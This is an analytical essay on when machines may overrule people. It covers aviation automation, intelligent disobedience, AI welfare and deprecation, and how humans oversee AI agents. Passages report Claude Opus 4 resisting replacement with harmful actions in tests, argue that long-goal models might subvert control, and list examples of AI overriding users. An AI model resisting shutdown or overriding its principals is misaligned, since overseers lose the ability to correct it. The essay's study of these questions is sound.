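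An appeal over one rerouted message isn't worth anyone's time, because the user can send it again. Losing an account or being treated as a child is more serious. ChatGPT already gives users some protection against mistaken age estimates. An adult placed in the teenage version can see that status in her settings and reverse it by sending a live photograph or an identity document to an outside company, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *كيف يتنبأ «ChatGPT» بعمر المستخدم ويُفعّل تجربة المراهقين؟*. OpenAI then stops estimating her age.

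Ninety days' warning is realistic, since OpenAI gave that much before retiring its o3 model in August 2026, though it gave only thirty days for GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that gives business customers more time by letting them keep selected older models for a limited transition period.

A model that is hurting people may have to be withdrawn sooner. But OpenAI kept GPT-4o available for six months after restoring it, so it can't have thought the danger was urgent enough to justify giving users only fifteen days' notice. If the danger was that urgent, the company should have said so and acted faster.

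### What European law already requires

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to a general right to notice and appeal. Under Article 17, a hosting service, which stores information for its users, must give reasons when it suspends an account or restricts the service because a user's content is illegal or breaks its terms. It must also disclose whether the decision was automated in any way. Article 20 requires online platforms to run a free complaints system in which qualified staff supervise decisions that software can't make alone.

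It is unclear how far either article covers a chatbot. ChatGPT stores its users' conversations, which resembles hosting, but the model writes its own side of them. The Act defines an online platform as a hosting service that also spreads users' information to the public, and a private chat doesn't do that. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far above the 45 million at which the Commission can classify a search engine as very large. A search engine with that status must assess and reduce risks, but its users get no right of appeal under Article 20. Even if ChatGPT counted as a hosting service, Article 17 probably wouldn't cover the router, because a user who sends a sad message hasn't broken any rule.

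Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the person has explicitly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

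One switched reply is probably not significant enough to fall under Article 22, but a locked account might be, particularly if someone needs it for work. Cases in between, such as months of rerouted conversations, are harder to judge. Human review doesn't necessarily take a decision outside Article 22. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A chatbot company whose reviewers nearly always followed the classifier might face the same argument. Article 22 also limits automated decisions based on health data, which could include a guess that somebody is suicidal.

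Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive of 2019 may matter more for changes to the model itself. It covers digital services that consumers get in exchange for money or, in most cases, personal data. A provider that changes such a service beyond what is needed to keep it working as agreed must have a valid reason in the contract and tell the consumer clearly. If the change harms her use of the service in more than a minor way, the provider must also give reasonable advance notice, and she can cancel without charge within thirty days unless she can keep the unchanged version at no extra cost. A subscriber who used GPT-4o to draft fiction has a plausible claim that its removal did more than minor harm, but one who found GPT-5 cold might not, because the test is meant to be objective.

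Users have the right to cancel, but cancelling doesn't bring the model back. Article 20 of the GDPR lets them obtain a copy of the personal data they provided. This should include their own messages, but it is less certain to include the replies.

### Consent given in advance

Some people want protection from their own later choices and can ask for it beforehand. In a *psychiatric advance directive*, a person who is well states which treatments she would accept or refuse in a crisis. Vermont let courts override such refusals for patients in compulsory care until a federal appeals court held in *Hargrave v. Vermont* (2003) that the law discriminated against people with mental illness.

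A *self-binding* directive goes further, because the person asks others to treat her even if she objects at the time. Dutch law provides for these directives. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021), Tania Gergel and colleagues report that 82 per cent of 565 British respondents with bipolar disorder supported the idea. Most supporters said illness distorted their thinking. Intervention carries out their own decision, as it does for a user who names a trusted contact.

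Gamblers can bar themselves from gambling without any diagnosis. GAMSTOP, a British scheme, lets a gambler exclude herself from all licensed online betting sites for six months, a year or five years, and she can't shorten the period. After the period ends, the exclusion continues until she asks to lift it and waits another 24 hours. Missouri's casinos originally offered only lifetime exclusion, but since 2012 people have been able to apply for removal after five years.

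A company that accepts a user's request to be locked out takes on some responsibility. Graham Calvert, a greyhound trainer, asked the bookmaker William Hill to close his telephone account, but it let him keep betting. An English judge held in 2008 that the company had owed him a duty of care because he had asked to be excluded. Calvert still lost the case because he would probably have ruined himself with other bookmakers. A chatbot user who locks herself out of one product can also open another, and no equivalent of GAMSTOP, the British self-exclusion scheme for online gambling, covers them all.

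Some advance decisions leave room for a later change of mind, and others don't. A competent patient can change her mind about a directive refusing treatment, because such directives usually take effect only once she can no longer decide for herself. A gambler who signs up to GAMSTOP can't leave early, however clear-headed she is. That seems fair, because she signed up to guard against changing her mind, and holding her to that decision only keeps her from betting for some months.

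A chatbot could use both approaches. If the woman going through a divorce asks ChatGPT to close at midnight for a month, the limit should hold for the month. She could tighten it immediately, but loosening it would take a day or two, as with deposit limits on British betting sites. If she has asked the company to alert her brother when she seems suicidal, she should be able to cancel that immediately, because she may now be afraid of him and the company can't check. The drawback is that some people will cancel an alert during the crisis they set it up for.

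Somebody also has to decide when the directive applies. In psychiatry, a clinician who has met the patient decides, whereas a chatbot company would often rely on a classifier. Users are safer binding themselves with rules based on facts that software can measure reliably, such as the time of day or the length of a session, and leaving judgements about their state of mind to a person.

### Choices that the product has shaped

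The most serious challenge to this view is that a chatbot can help produce the preference it then satisfies. The Decoder reports that OpenAI trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of comparisons in which users picked the answer they preferred, and that, according to the New York Times, the company judged ChatGPT's success by how often people came back. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. Feinberg himself held that manipulation makes a choice less voluntary, so the people who begged to keep GPT-4o were perhaps the least able to judge whether it should be kept.

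Some of them probably were. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. Soft paternalism, which anti-paternalists accept, permits intervening when someone has such a delusion. But the same article quotes Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, who says the model talked him out of suicide. Neither the collected cases nor Estrella's account shows how the typical user fared.

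The argument also applies to too many people if wanting to keep the model counts as evidence that a user shouldn't have it. A novelist who had spent a year learning to work with GPT-4o would then look as impaired as someone who thought it was in love with him. Evidence of impairment has to be something other than the user's disagreement with the company, such as what he believes about the model or whether he still sleeps and goes to work.

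If training for engagement did weaken users' judgement, there is reason to doubt that the company that did the training should decide for them. It can fix its product without declaring anyone incompetent, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering update. It can also let adults choose more protection. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that has tighter limits on subjects such as self-harm and doesn't suggest that it has feelings for the user. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, takes this as proof that the company knowingly leaves adults with a more harmful product. Imposing the teenage limits on every adult would be the paternalism that Mill rejected, but OpenAI could offer them as a setting.

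## When the machine may refuse or overrule a person

Airbus designs its airliners so that flight-control software can overrule the pilot, even though she has no time to object when it does. People give three reasons for letting a machine refuse or overrule its operator: the machine may judge the situation better, the order may be one that nobody should carry out, or the machine may have interests of its own. The last is by far the most speculative. Each reason supports a different limit on human control, so a person can accept one without accepting the others.

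### When the machine is the better judge

On Airbus airliners from the A320 onwards, the pilot's sidestick sends commands to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers normally keep the aircraft inside its *flight envelope*, the range of speeds, angles and loads in which it can fly safely. An A320 pilot then can't bank beyond 67 degrees by holding the stick fully to one side, or stall the aircraft by pulling the stick fully back. Boeing's 777 also resists such manoeuvres, but its pilot can carry them out by using more force.

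Airbus's design helped in January 2009, when geese disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 and Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed his A320 on the Hudson River. Investigators found that the software let him pull the stick fully back just before touchdown without any risk of stalling. It also weakened his last nose-up commands, so the nose rose less than he commanded.

Automatic emergency braking acts for a driver who hasn't reacted to an obstacle. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared American crash records in 2017. Cars that only warned the driver hit the vehicle ahead 27 per cent less often than cars with neither feature, and cars that also braked automatically hit it 50 per cent less often. The cars and their owners may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that a warning alone often comes too late. Under United Nations vehicle rules,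 the driver can still interrupt the braking with a deliberate action, such as pressing the accelerator hard.

The European Union has required speed assistance in every new car since July 2024, but the driver stays in charge. The system reads signs or maps and may beep, vibrate, push back through the accelerator pedal or reduce the engine's power. The driver can exceed the limit by pressing harder, or switch the system off until the next time the car starts. Without these overrides, a car whose camera misread a sign could hold the driver to 30 km/h on a motorway, which would be dangerous.

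Whether a person should have the last word depends partly on how often she would use it wrongly. Suppose that in 10,000 emergencies a machine responds wrongly in 1 per cent and a person acting alone would do so in 5 per cent (invented figures). The machine makes 100 mistakes and the person 500. Now let her override the machine. If she corrects half its mistakes but also overrules it in 2 per cent of the cases where it was right, the total is

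100 × 0.5 + 9,900 × 0.02 = 248

so the override makes things worse than leaving the machine alone. It helps only if she wrongly overrules the machine less than about once in 200 cases.

Comparing how often the person and the machine are wrong treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they rarely are. ACM Ubiquity's *Can Robots Be Trusted?* predicts serious problems from machines that outperform people "most of the time". If the machine's rare mistakes are catastrophic and the person's are mostly minor, the person should keep the override even though the machine is wrong less often.

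### The software that pushed the nose down

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down in that situation. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a large surface on the tail, and could overpower the smaller surface that the pilots controlled with the column. It relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air.

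In the two crashes that led to the grounding, the sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down for up to ten seconds. When the pilots corrected this with the electric trim switches, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed again. On the Lion Air flight this happened more than twenty times. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the crew didn't know it existed. About 80 per cent of the fleet also lacked a working alert for disagreement between the aircraft's two sensors.

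By the second crash, pilots had a procedure for cutting power to the electric trim. The Ethiopian Airlines crew followed it, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They restored power to use the electric trim, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study safety and human error, use these crashes to explain when machine authority becomes dangerous. They describe automation that takes actions suited to a different situation from the one it is in. MCAS was *wrong* because it acted on false information about the aircraft's position. It was *strong* because Boeing had given it the power to take control from the pilots, and *silent* because the cockpit didn't show them what it was doing. They add that such systems are often difficult to redirect, as the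 Ethiopian crew found.

Airbus's protection is also strong and can also be wrong. In November 2014, two of the three angle sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in the same position during its climb from Bilbao. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct, because the other two matched. They pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The pilots had enough altitude to stop the descent with the stick. They then consulted engineers on the ground and switched off two of the air-data units, which turned off the protection.

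An emergency may also call for an action the designers didn't foresee. In *When Machines Go Rogue*, Wise describes a Dassault Falcon 7X business jet that suddenly pitched into a steep climb over Malaysia in 2011. The copilot saved it by rolling it hard onto its side. A fixed limit on bank angle, like the A320's, might have prevented that roll.

When regulators let the 737 MAX fly again, its new software compared both sensors and shut MCAS off if they disagreed. MCAS could act only once for each high-nose event, and only as strongly as the pilots could counter with the column. Dekker and Woods want designers to go beyond repairing one system. They want wrong, strong and silent automation treated as a leading hazard in every system with this much authority, and they want designers to plan how the people supervising it will notice and redirect it.

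*Wrong, Strong, and Silent* draws its lessons from accidents, so it explains how machine authority fails but can't show how often machines do better than people. Cicchino's crash comparison is better evidence on that. A designer who accepts both findings can still let a machine act first when there are only seconds to respond, provided the person can see what it is doing and take back control.

### Intelligent disobedience

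A guide dog that refuses to lead a blind person into traffic disobeys the order because following it would defeat the order's purpose. Trainers call this *intelligent disobedience*. Mirsky (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* that AI systems working with people should have the same ability, because a teammate that only follows orders can't contribute its own knowledge.

Mirsky and the roboticist Peter Stone break the decision into five steps. For example, a guide robot whose handler tells it to turn left needs a standing goal, such as keeping her safe. It must also work out what she wants now (to reach the pharmacy) and how she plans to get there (by the next crossing), then check whether that plan fits both goals. If the crossing is closed for roadworks, the robot *mediates* by suggesting another route, asking what she prefers or, as a last resort, overriding her. The left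 turn itself may be safe, so a robot that checked only the immediate order would miss the problem.

Mirsky adapts the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. Her table gives an example of disobedience at each.

| Level | What the system does | Example of disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| L0: no autonomy | A factory arm repeats fixed movements | None that is deliberate; a faulty motor may look like disobedience |
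| L1: support | A grammar checker suggests corrections | It corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion |
| L2: occasional autonomy | A robotic vacuum cleans a room it has mapped | It stops cleaning, against orders, because a small animal is in its path |
| L3: limited autonomy | A surgical robot stitches a wound and calls the surgeon if something unexpected happens | It pauses the surgeon's own stitching when it detects unexpected bleeding |
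| L4: full autonomy under constraints | A warehouse robot manages stock inside a fence | It crosses a restricted safety zone in an emergency |
| L5: full autonomy | A digital agronomist runs a farm without human oversight | It switches the farm to a type of plant outside its original mission |

Some of the examples are much harder to defend than the guide dog. Mirsky says in the text that at L1 the user decides whether to accept a correction, yet in her example the grammar checker overrules the user. A lawyer may have dismissed the correction because the parties agreed on the odd wording. The surgeon at L3 may be stitching because the patient is bleeding, in which case the robot's pause could do harm.

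Disobedience also changes in kind at higher levels. At L2 the machine mostly declines to act, which leaves the blind person safely on the pavement. At L3 and L4 it takes control or breaks a limit that somebody set, so its errors are harder for anyone else to correct. Mirsky considers disobedience at L4 and above beyond current systems because they can't yet deliberate well enough about conflicting goals.

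Mirsky suggests starting in settings where the machine and its human teammates fully share the same objectives, and she wants designers to keep "ultimate control". People want an unconditional stop because they doubt a system's goals, and the first condition assumes there is no such doubt. That assumption is more reasonable for a guide robot on a marked route than for a general-purpose agent. She also recognises that an attacker could exploit the power to disobey by persuading a system to override its own safeguards, so the power to disobey would itself need safeguards.

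A later paper, *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026), models the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader gives an instruction, and the machine, as the follower, decides whether to carry it out.

### Refusing an order and resisting correction

A system *declines* when it won't take part in something and says so. It *resists* when it tries to keep people from stopping or changing it, for example by lying to them, sabotaging their work or copying itself elsewhere. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith use this distinction to compare Claude to a conscientious objector, who won't fight but doesn't sabotage the army.

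**An order to cause harm**
Suppose a shop learns that an electric heater it sells has caught fire in several homes, and a manager tells the shop's AI agent to assure customers that the heater is safe. The agent should refuse, tell the manager that it is refusing, and leave customers' complaints for a person to answer. It shouldn't pretend to comply or lock the manager out of the system.

Askell and Carlsmith discuss a model that finds evidence of massive fraud by the business using it. They recommend that the model raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take more drastic action, such as warning the business's customers, because it may not know the context, somebody may have planted the evidence, and many copies could repeat the same mistake. They also want it to object before starting if possible, just as a surgeon should decline a doubtful operation beforehand rather than walk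 out halfway through.

This caution can allow harm, because the manager can write the false message himself, and people may then be burned in fires that a warning would have prevented. Anthropic accepts that risk even in extreme cases. Claude must never help with a biological attack, but it also must not undermine legitimate human oversight, even to prevent one.

**A machine may refuse an order from someone who has no authority to give it.** If a stranger claims to be the new head of payments and tells the agent to raise its refund limit, the agent can ignore him without being disobedient. The case is harder if he has stolen the whole system. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude no longer has a duty to support oversight and correction by whoever controls it if its weights have been stolen or if that person is an insider bypassing Anthropic's official procedures.

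Someone who steals a model can make their orders look official, and an unusual order from the rightful owner can look like theft. A model allowed to actively resist anyone it judges illegitimate could therefore resist its owner by mistake. Doing nothing is much safer because it gives the thief no help and leaves the owner free to take back control. Askell and Carlsmith note that refusal never breaks Claude's absolute prohibitions, although it may conflict with Claude's other duties.

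An agent's right to decline an order to act doesn't include a right to decline an order to stop. Suppose the head of payments tells the agent to stop while it is working through a queue of refunds. It may explain that forty customers are still waiting, but it has to stop. The manager can still write the message about the heater if the agent refuses to, but an agent that refuses to halt is resisting, because it keeps acting against the decision of the head of payments.

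Obeying a stop command literally can be dangerous, so the designer has to decide beforehand what the safe state is. If a passenger tells a driverless car to stop on a railway crossing, the car should clear the tracks first. With that rule built in, the car doesn't have to judge each time whether to obey the passenger.

Even a model trained to respect this distinction might find reasons to disregard it. A participant in *Claude's new constitution*, an online discussion, relays the argument that a model with long-term goals could more easily conclude that it must subvert human control for the greater good than a model that only follows the day's instructions. He replies that other companies will also give their models long-term goals, through instructions instead of training. He may be right, but then those models would pose the same risk.

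### Whether an AI system has interests of its own

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its models the ability to end conversations in its consumer apps, partly for the models' sake. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) explains that in tests before its release, Opus 4 showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and "apparent distress" when users kept demanding harmful content. In simulations, it tended to end such conversations when it could.

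Claude's ability to end conversations limits users very little. Claude may end a conversation only after repeated attempts to redirect it have failed, or when the user asks it to. The user can immediately start a new conversation or continue the old one by editing an earlier message. Claude is supposed to stay with a user in immediate danger, which puts the user's safety above any interest the model may have. A reporter tried to trigger the feature for The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, but Claude kept chatting.

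From 12 November, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) bans "sustained and needless" abuse or cruelty towards its models in extreme cases. Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026) reports that ordinary frustration and dark fiction remain allowed. The main penalty is still that Claude ends the conversation, according to Geo News' *Anthropic's new policy allows Claude to end abusive conversations* (2026).

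All this matters morally only if the models have *moral status*, meaning that how people treat them matters for the models' own sake. Askell and Carlsmith call Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain", but think the possibility is serious enough to justify caution. Anthropic therefore favours precautions that are easy to take, which could be worthwhile even if the models are unlikely to have moral status.

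Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, is certain that AIs have no welfare to protect. "AIs are not conscious. They do not feel, experience, or suffer," he wrote in an essay quoted by Geo News. He also thinks that giving rights to a technology that may become far more capable than people would be "a recipe for disaster". Pope Leo XIV contrasts algorithms that compile data with memories whose depth "only the human soul can recognise".

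Another critic, Josh Albrecht, argues that advocating for "model welfare" competes directly with the causes of people and animals who really suffer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Albrecht and replies, in *Arguments About AI Consciousness Remain Highly Motivated and At Best Overconfident*, that cruelty is a habit, and that someone who is cruel to an AI becomes crueller to people too. This claim could justify Anthropic's rule even if Claude feels nothing, but Mowshowitz gives no data for it.

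The models' own statements don't settle the matter. Developers train them on human writing, in which almost everyone who faces an ending has feelings about it. Mowshowitz takes model welfare seriously, yet he warns in *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5* that a model's answers about its inner life depend heavily on who is asking and why. A model may also have learned in training to say it is content, so reports of contentment are no better as evidence than reports of distress.

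AI systems could also show concern for each other. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how five models treated other models in seven settings. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most likely to support a subordinate agent that expressed distress, and the most likely to include protections in experiments on other models, such as a way for them to leave. Cassel and colleagues point out that such regard could help misaligned agents cooperate. It might also make a model a poor choice for a monitor that has to shut down another model.

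### Pausing a model and deleting it

Even if an AI system has interests, stopping it may still be permissible. People have full moral status, yet the law allows police to detain them and doctors to quarantine them in an emergency. They are owed a good reason, a time limit, and a chance to resume their lives. Pausing an AI system can meet similar conditions because it preserves the system's state. Deleting the last copy of a model can't, because nobody could reverse the deletion if the model later turned out to matter morally.

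Anthropic's policy on old models follows this reasoning. Requests to a retired model fail, as Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains. But in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of those in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews each model before retirement and records its preferences, without promising to act on them. Claude Sonnet 3.6, the first model in this programme, was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked for more help for users who would miss it.

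Anthropic also has a safety reason for promising to keep a model's weights. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its replacement and, when it had no other option, took harmful actions to avoid it. The promise might give a model less reason to resist being stopped, if the model believed it.

A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a commercial cloud service will store for roughly $50 a month, though protecting the copy from thieves costs much more. Keeping a model available to users is expensive because the cost rises with every additional model. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available after retiring it in January 2026, and publishes the model's essays. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not promise the same for other models.

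Some people think retirement itself wrongs a model, even if its weights survive. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an essay written on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) reports that many older Claude models are strongly averse to retirement and calls retiring them an act of disrespect. Newer models are much less averse, which Starlight suspects is a sign of unhealthy adaptation to Anthropic. But if both aversion and its absence count as evidence of mistreatment, it is hard to see what result would count against the claim.

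Preserving the weights also may not preserve whatever has the interests. A model uses the same weights in every conversation, and they contain none of the memory that builds up in a particular one. If the interests belong to the model as a whole, storing the weights means the model could be run again. If they belong to each separate conversation, a user ends a conversation that has interests every time she deletes a chat, and Anthropic's promise doesn't protect it. Nobody knows which of these views is right, or whether either is.

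The uncertainty matters less for emergency stops, because under the Lieu–Moran bill the company would keep the weights, so officials could stop a model without destroying it. Protecting people would conflict with preserving the model only if the stored copy were itself too dangerous to keep, for instance because thieves could use it to build weapons. In that case, the danger to people is a far stronger reason to delete the copy than the model's unproven interest is to keep it. Deleting a stolen copy is less of a problem, because the developer still has the original.

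## How well people use the power to override

People who can override an AI system have to notice that something is wrong and judge it correctly, whether they are a support worker restricting the refund agent, an official ordering a shutdown or a reviewer reading a flagged conversation. Some people fail to step in when they should, and others overrule the system when it was right. Few studies measure both errors, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. For example, refusing every request would stop all the dangerous ones but also block the safe ones.

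### Pilots who land anyway

Airlines set limits for a landing approach, for example on speed and rate of descent. If an approach is outside these limits, or *unstable*, below a certain height, the pilot must *go around*, which means breaking off the landing, climbing away and trying again. Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) reports that about 4 per cent of approaches are unstable and that only about 3 per cent of those end in a go-around.

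In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, Blajev and Curtis (2017) surveyed flight crews and managers online, in separate surveys, to find out why pilots land when airline policy requires a go-around. Pilots considered the policy's limits unrealistic and underestimated the danger of landing outside them. Managers also thought the risk was low and did little to enforce the policy. Pilots had the authority to go around, since it is a normal manoeuvre that their airline requires.

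Going around has risks too, though. Crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as taking the aircraft beyond its performance limits. If pilots had gone around on all 400 unstable approaches, about 40 might have had such an outcome. Blajev and Curtis accept that the Foundation's guidelines may encourage go-arounds when landing would carry very little risk. Some of the 388 landings that broke the rule were therefore probably the right decision.

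Their claim that going around could prevent 54 per cent of all accidents is weaker. About 65 per cent of accidents happen during approach and landing, and a go-around could have prevented 83 per cent of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway. The 54 per cent figure comes from multiplying these two, which is valid only if a go-around would prevent other kinds of approach and landing accidents just as often. Besides, just over half of the landing excursions followed a fully stable approach and went wrong only during the landing itself, so perfect obedience to the approach limits wouldn't have prevented them.

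### A few seconds at the wheel

A pilot on approach is following the flight, but the driver of an automated car may be reading when she has to take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. Drivers who had nothing else to do typically took about 4.6 seconds and those who were reading about 6.1, but the slowest took nearly 26. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 185 metres in 6.1 seconds and nearly 800 in 26.

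Drivers react faster when there is an obstacle ahead, but they can take the wheel before they are in control of the car. *Transition to Manual* (2014), a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering. An override rule that relies on a person taking over within a few seconds will work for some drivers and fail for others, and the designer can't know which kind of driver will be using the car.

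Help from a machine can also make people less likely to notice a problem. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flight task. Some had a computer that usually warned them when something needed attention. They missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to flag, while volunteers who watched the gauges without a computer missed 3 per cent of the same events. Some of those with the computer also followed its advice when it was wrong, even though reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it. Psychologists call this tendency *automation bias*.

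### Judges and managers who overruled the algorithm

Pilots and drivers mostly fail by intervening too rarely or too late, whereas American bail judges override freely and most do it badly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where an algorithm scores each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested, and recommends release or detention. The judge makes the final decision.

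A strict judge sees less misconduct than a lenient one simply because she releases fewer people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked how many of the 80 with the lowest scores would have missed court or committed a new offence. On average, the judges' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's, or about 24 extra cases per 1,000 people released. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better by tossing a coin.

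The comparison is incomplete because nobody knows what a jailed defendant, who can't miss his court date, would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues had to estimate this. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so lenient judges released the sort of people whom strict judges detained, and the estimate relies on those releases. Without it, the share of judges who did worse could lie anywhere between 0 and 98 per cent. The result is still uncertain, though it held up under several estimation methods.

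The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so an auditor who only counted overrides couldn't have identified them. Their experience and political affiliations were also similar, though far fewer had worked in law enforcement. They seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances when setting bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

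Hiring managers made similar mistakes. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a computer-scored test for low-skilled service jobs. Workers stayed about 15 per cent longer after the firms adopted it. Managers who more often hired against the test's ranking hired people who left sooner. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found no sign that these hires made up for leaving sooner by being more productive.

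*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, a person working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone, by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The pair tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI to begin with, but adding the person made the result worse when the AI was better. These experiments predate today's models. Models have improved since then and people haven't, so the AI is probably now the better of the two for more decisions, although newer models may also produce better explanations, which would make them easier to check.

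### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers. Until August 2026, by default it asked users before running a command or changing a file, though they could let it approve its own actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions.

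Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but someone who has already refused a bad command at the approval prompt has less reason to interrupt later, so some of the increase may only reflect a change in when people object. A count of interruptions also doesn't measure whether people stepped in at the right moments. In almost a third of interruptions, people gave the agent corrections or missing technical information, and in 17 per cent they interrupted because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

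Users who do get approval prompts rarely refuse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 per cent of them, and the company later put the figure at 97 per cent. These rates could reflect either carelessness or careful review, since a careful person would approve 97 commands in 100 if 97 were harmless. To find out whether people are reading the prompts, a tester has to include a harmful command and see whether they refuse it.

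Anthropic did. As Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would never actually run. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. *Auto mode*, in which a classifier checks the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The published totals give this breakdown:

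| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. In the off-switch example, waiting would still be slightly better than acting at once if the person missed that many bad actions and refused 3 per cent of the good ones.

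The testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts. Researchers call this decline *approval fatigue*. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the planted command at random, so the results after fifty prompts may come disproportionately from the people who click fastest. Fatigue also can't explain why testers missed about five in six dangerous commands early in a session.

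The company was testing its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with these results. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

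People did better in an independent experiment, though still not well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 34 participants approved or rejected an agent's actions one at a time. Seven of the actions went beyond what the agent was entitled to do, and participants let through 40.3 per cent of them. This result may differ from Anthropic's partly because of how often the danger came up, as a programmer may go for days without seeing a dangerous command. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did.

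The effect of experience on people's scrutiny is harder to measure outside an experiment. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. From the first tenth to the last, comments on particular lines of code fell by 22 per cent. The submissions weren't getting smaller, and approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over roughly the same months.

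Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who trusted the agents more would still inspect the code just as closely. But I expect better code would also attract fewer comments, since there is less to criticise.

 The developers updated all four main agents during those months, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of how good the code was.

People also approve too much for reasons other than fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds pressure to deliver and the need to keep moving. Some prompts also don't give people enough information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reports partly to the way users reviewed an agent's actions. In 80 of them, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. One such prompt was a request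 to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

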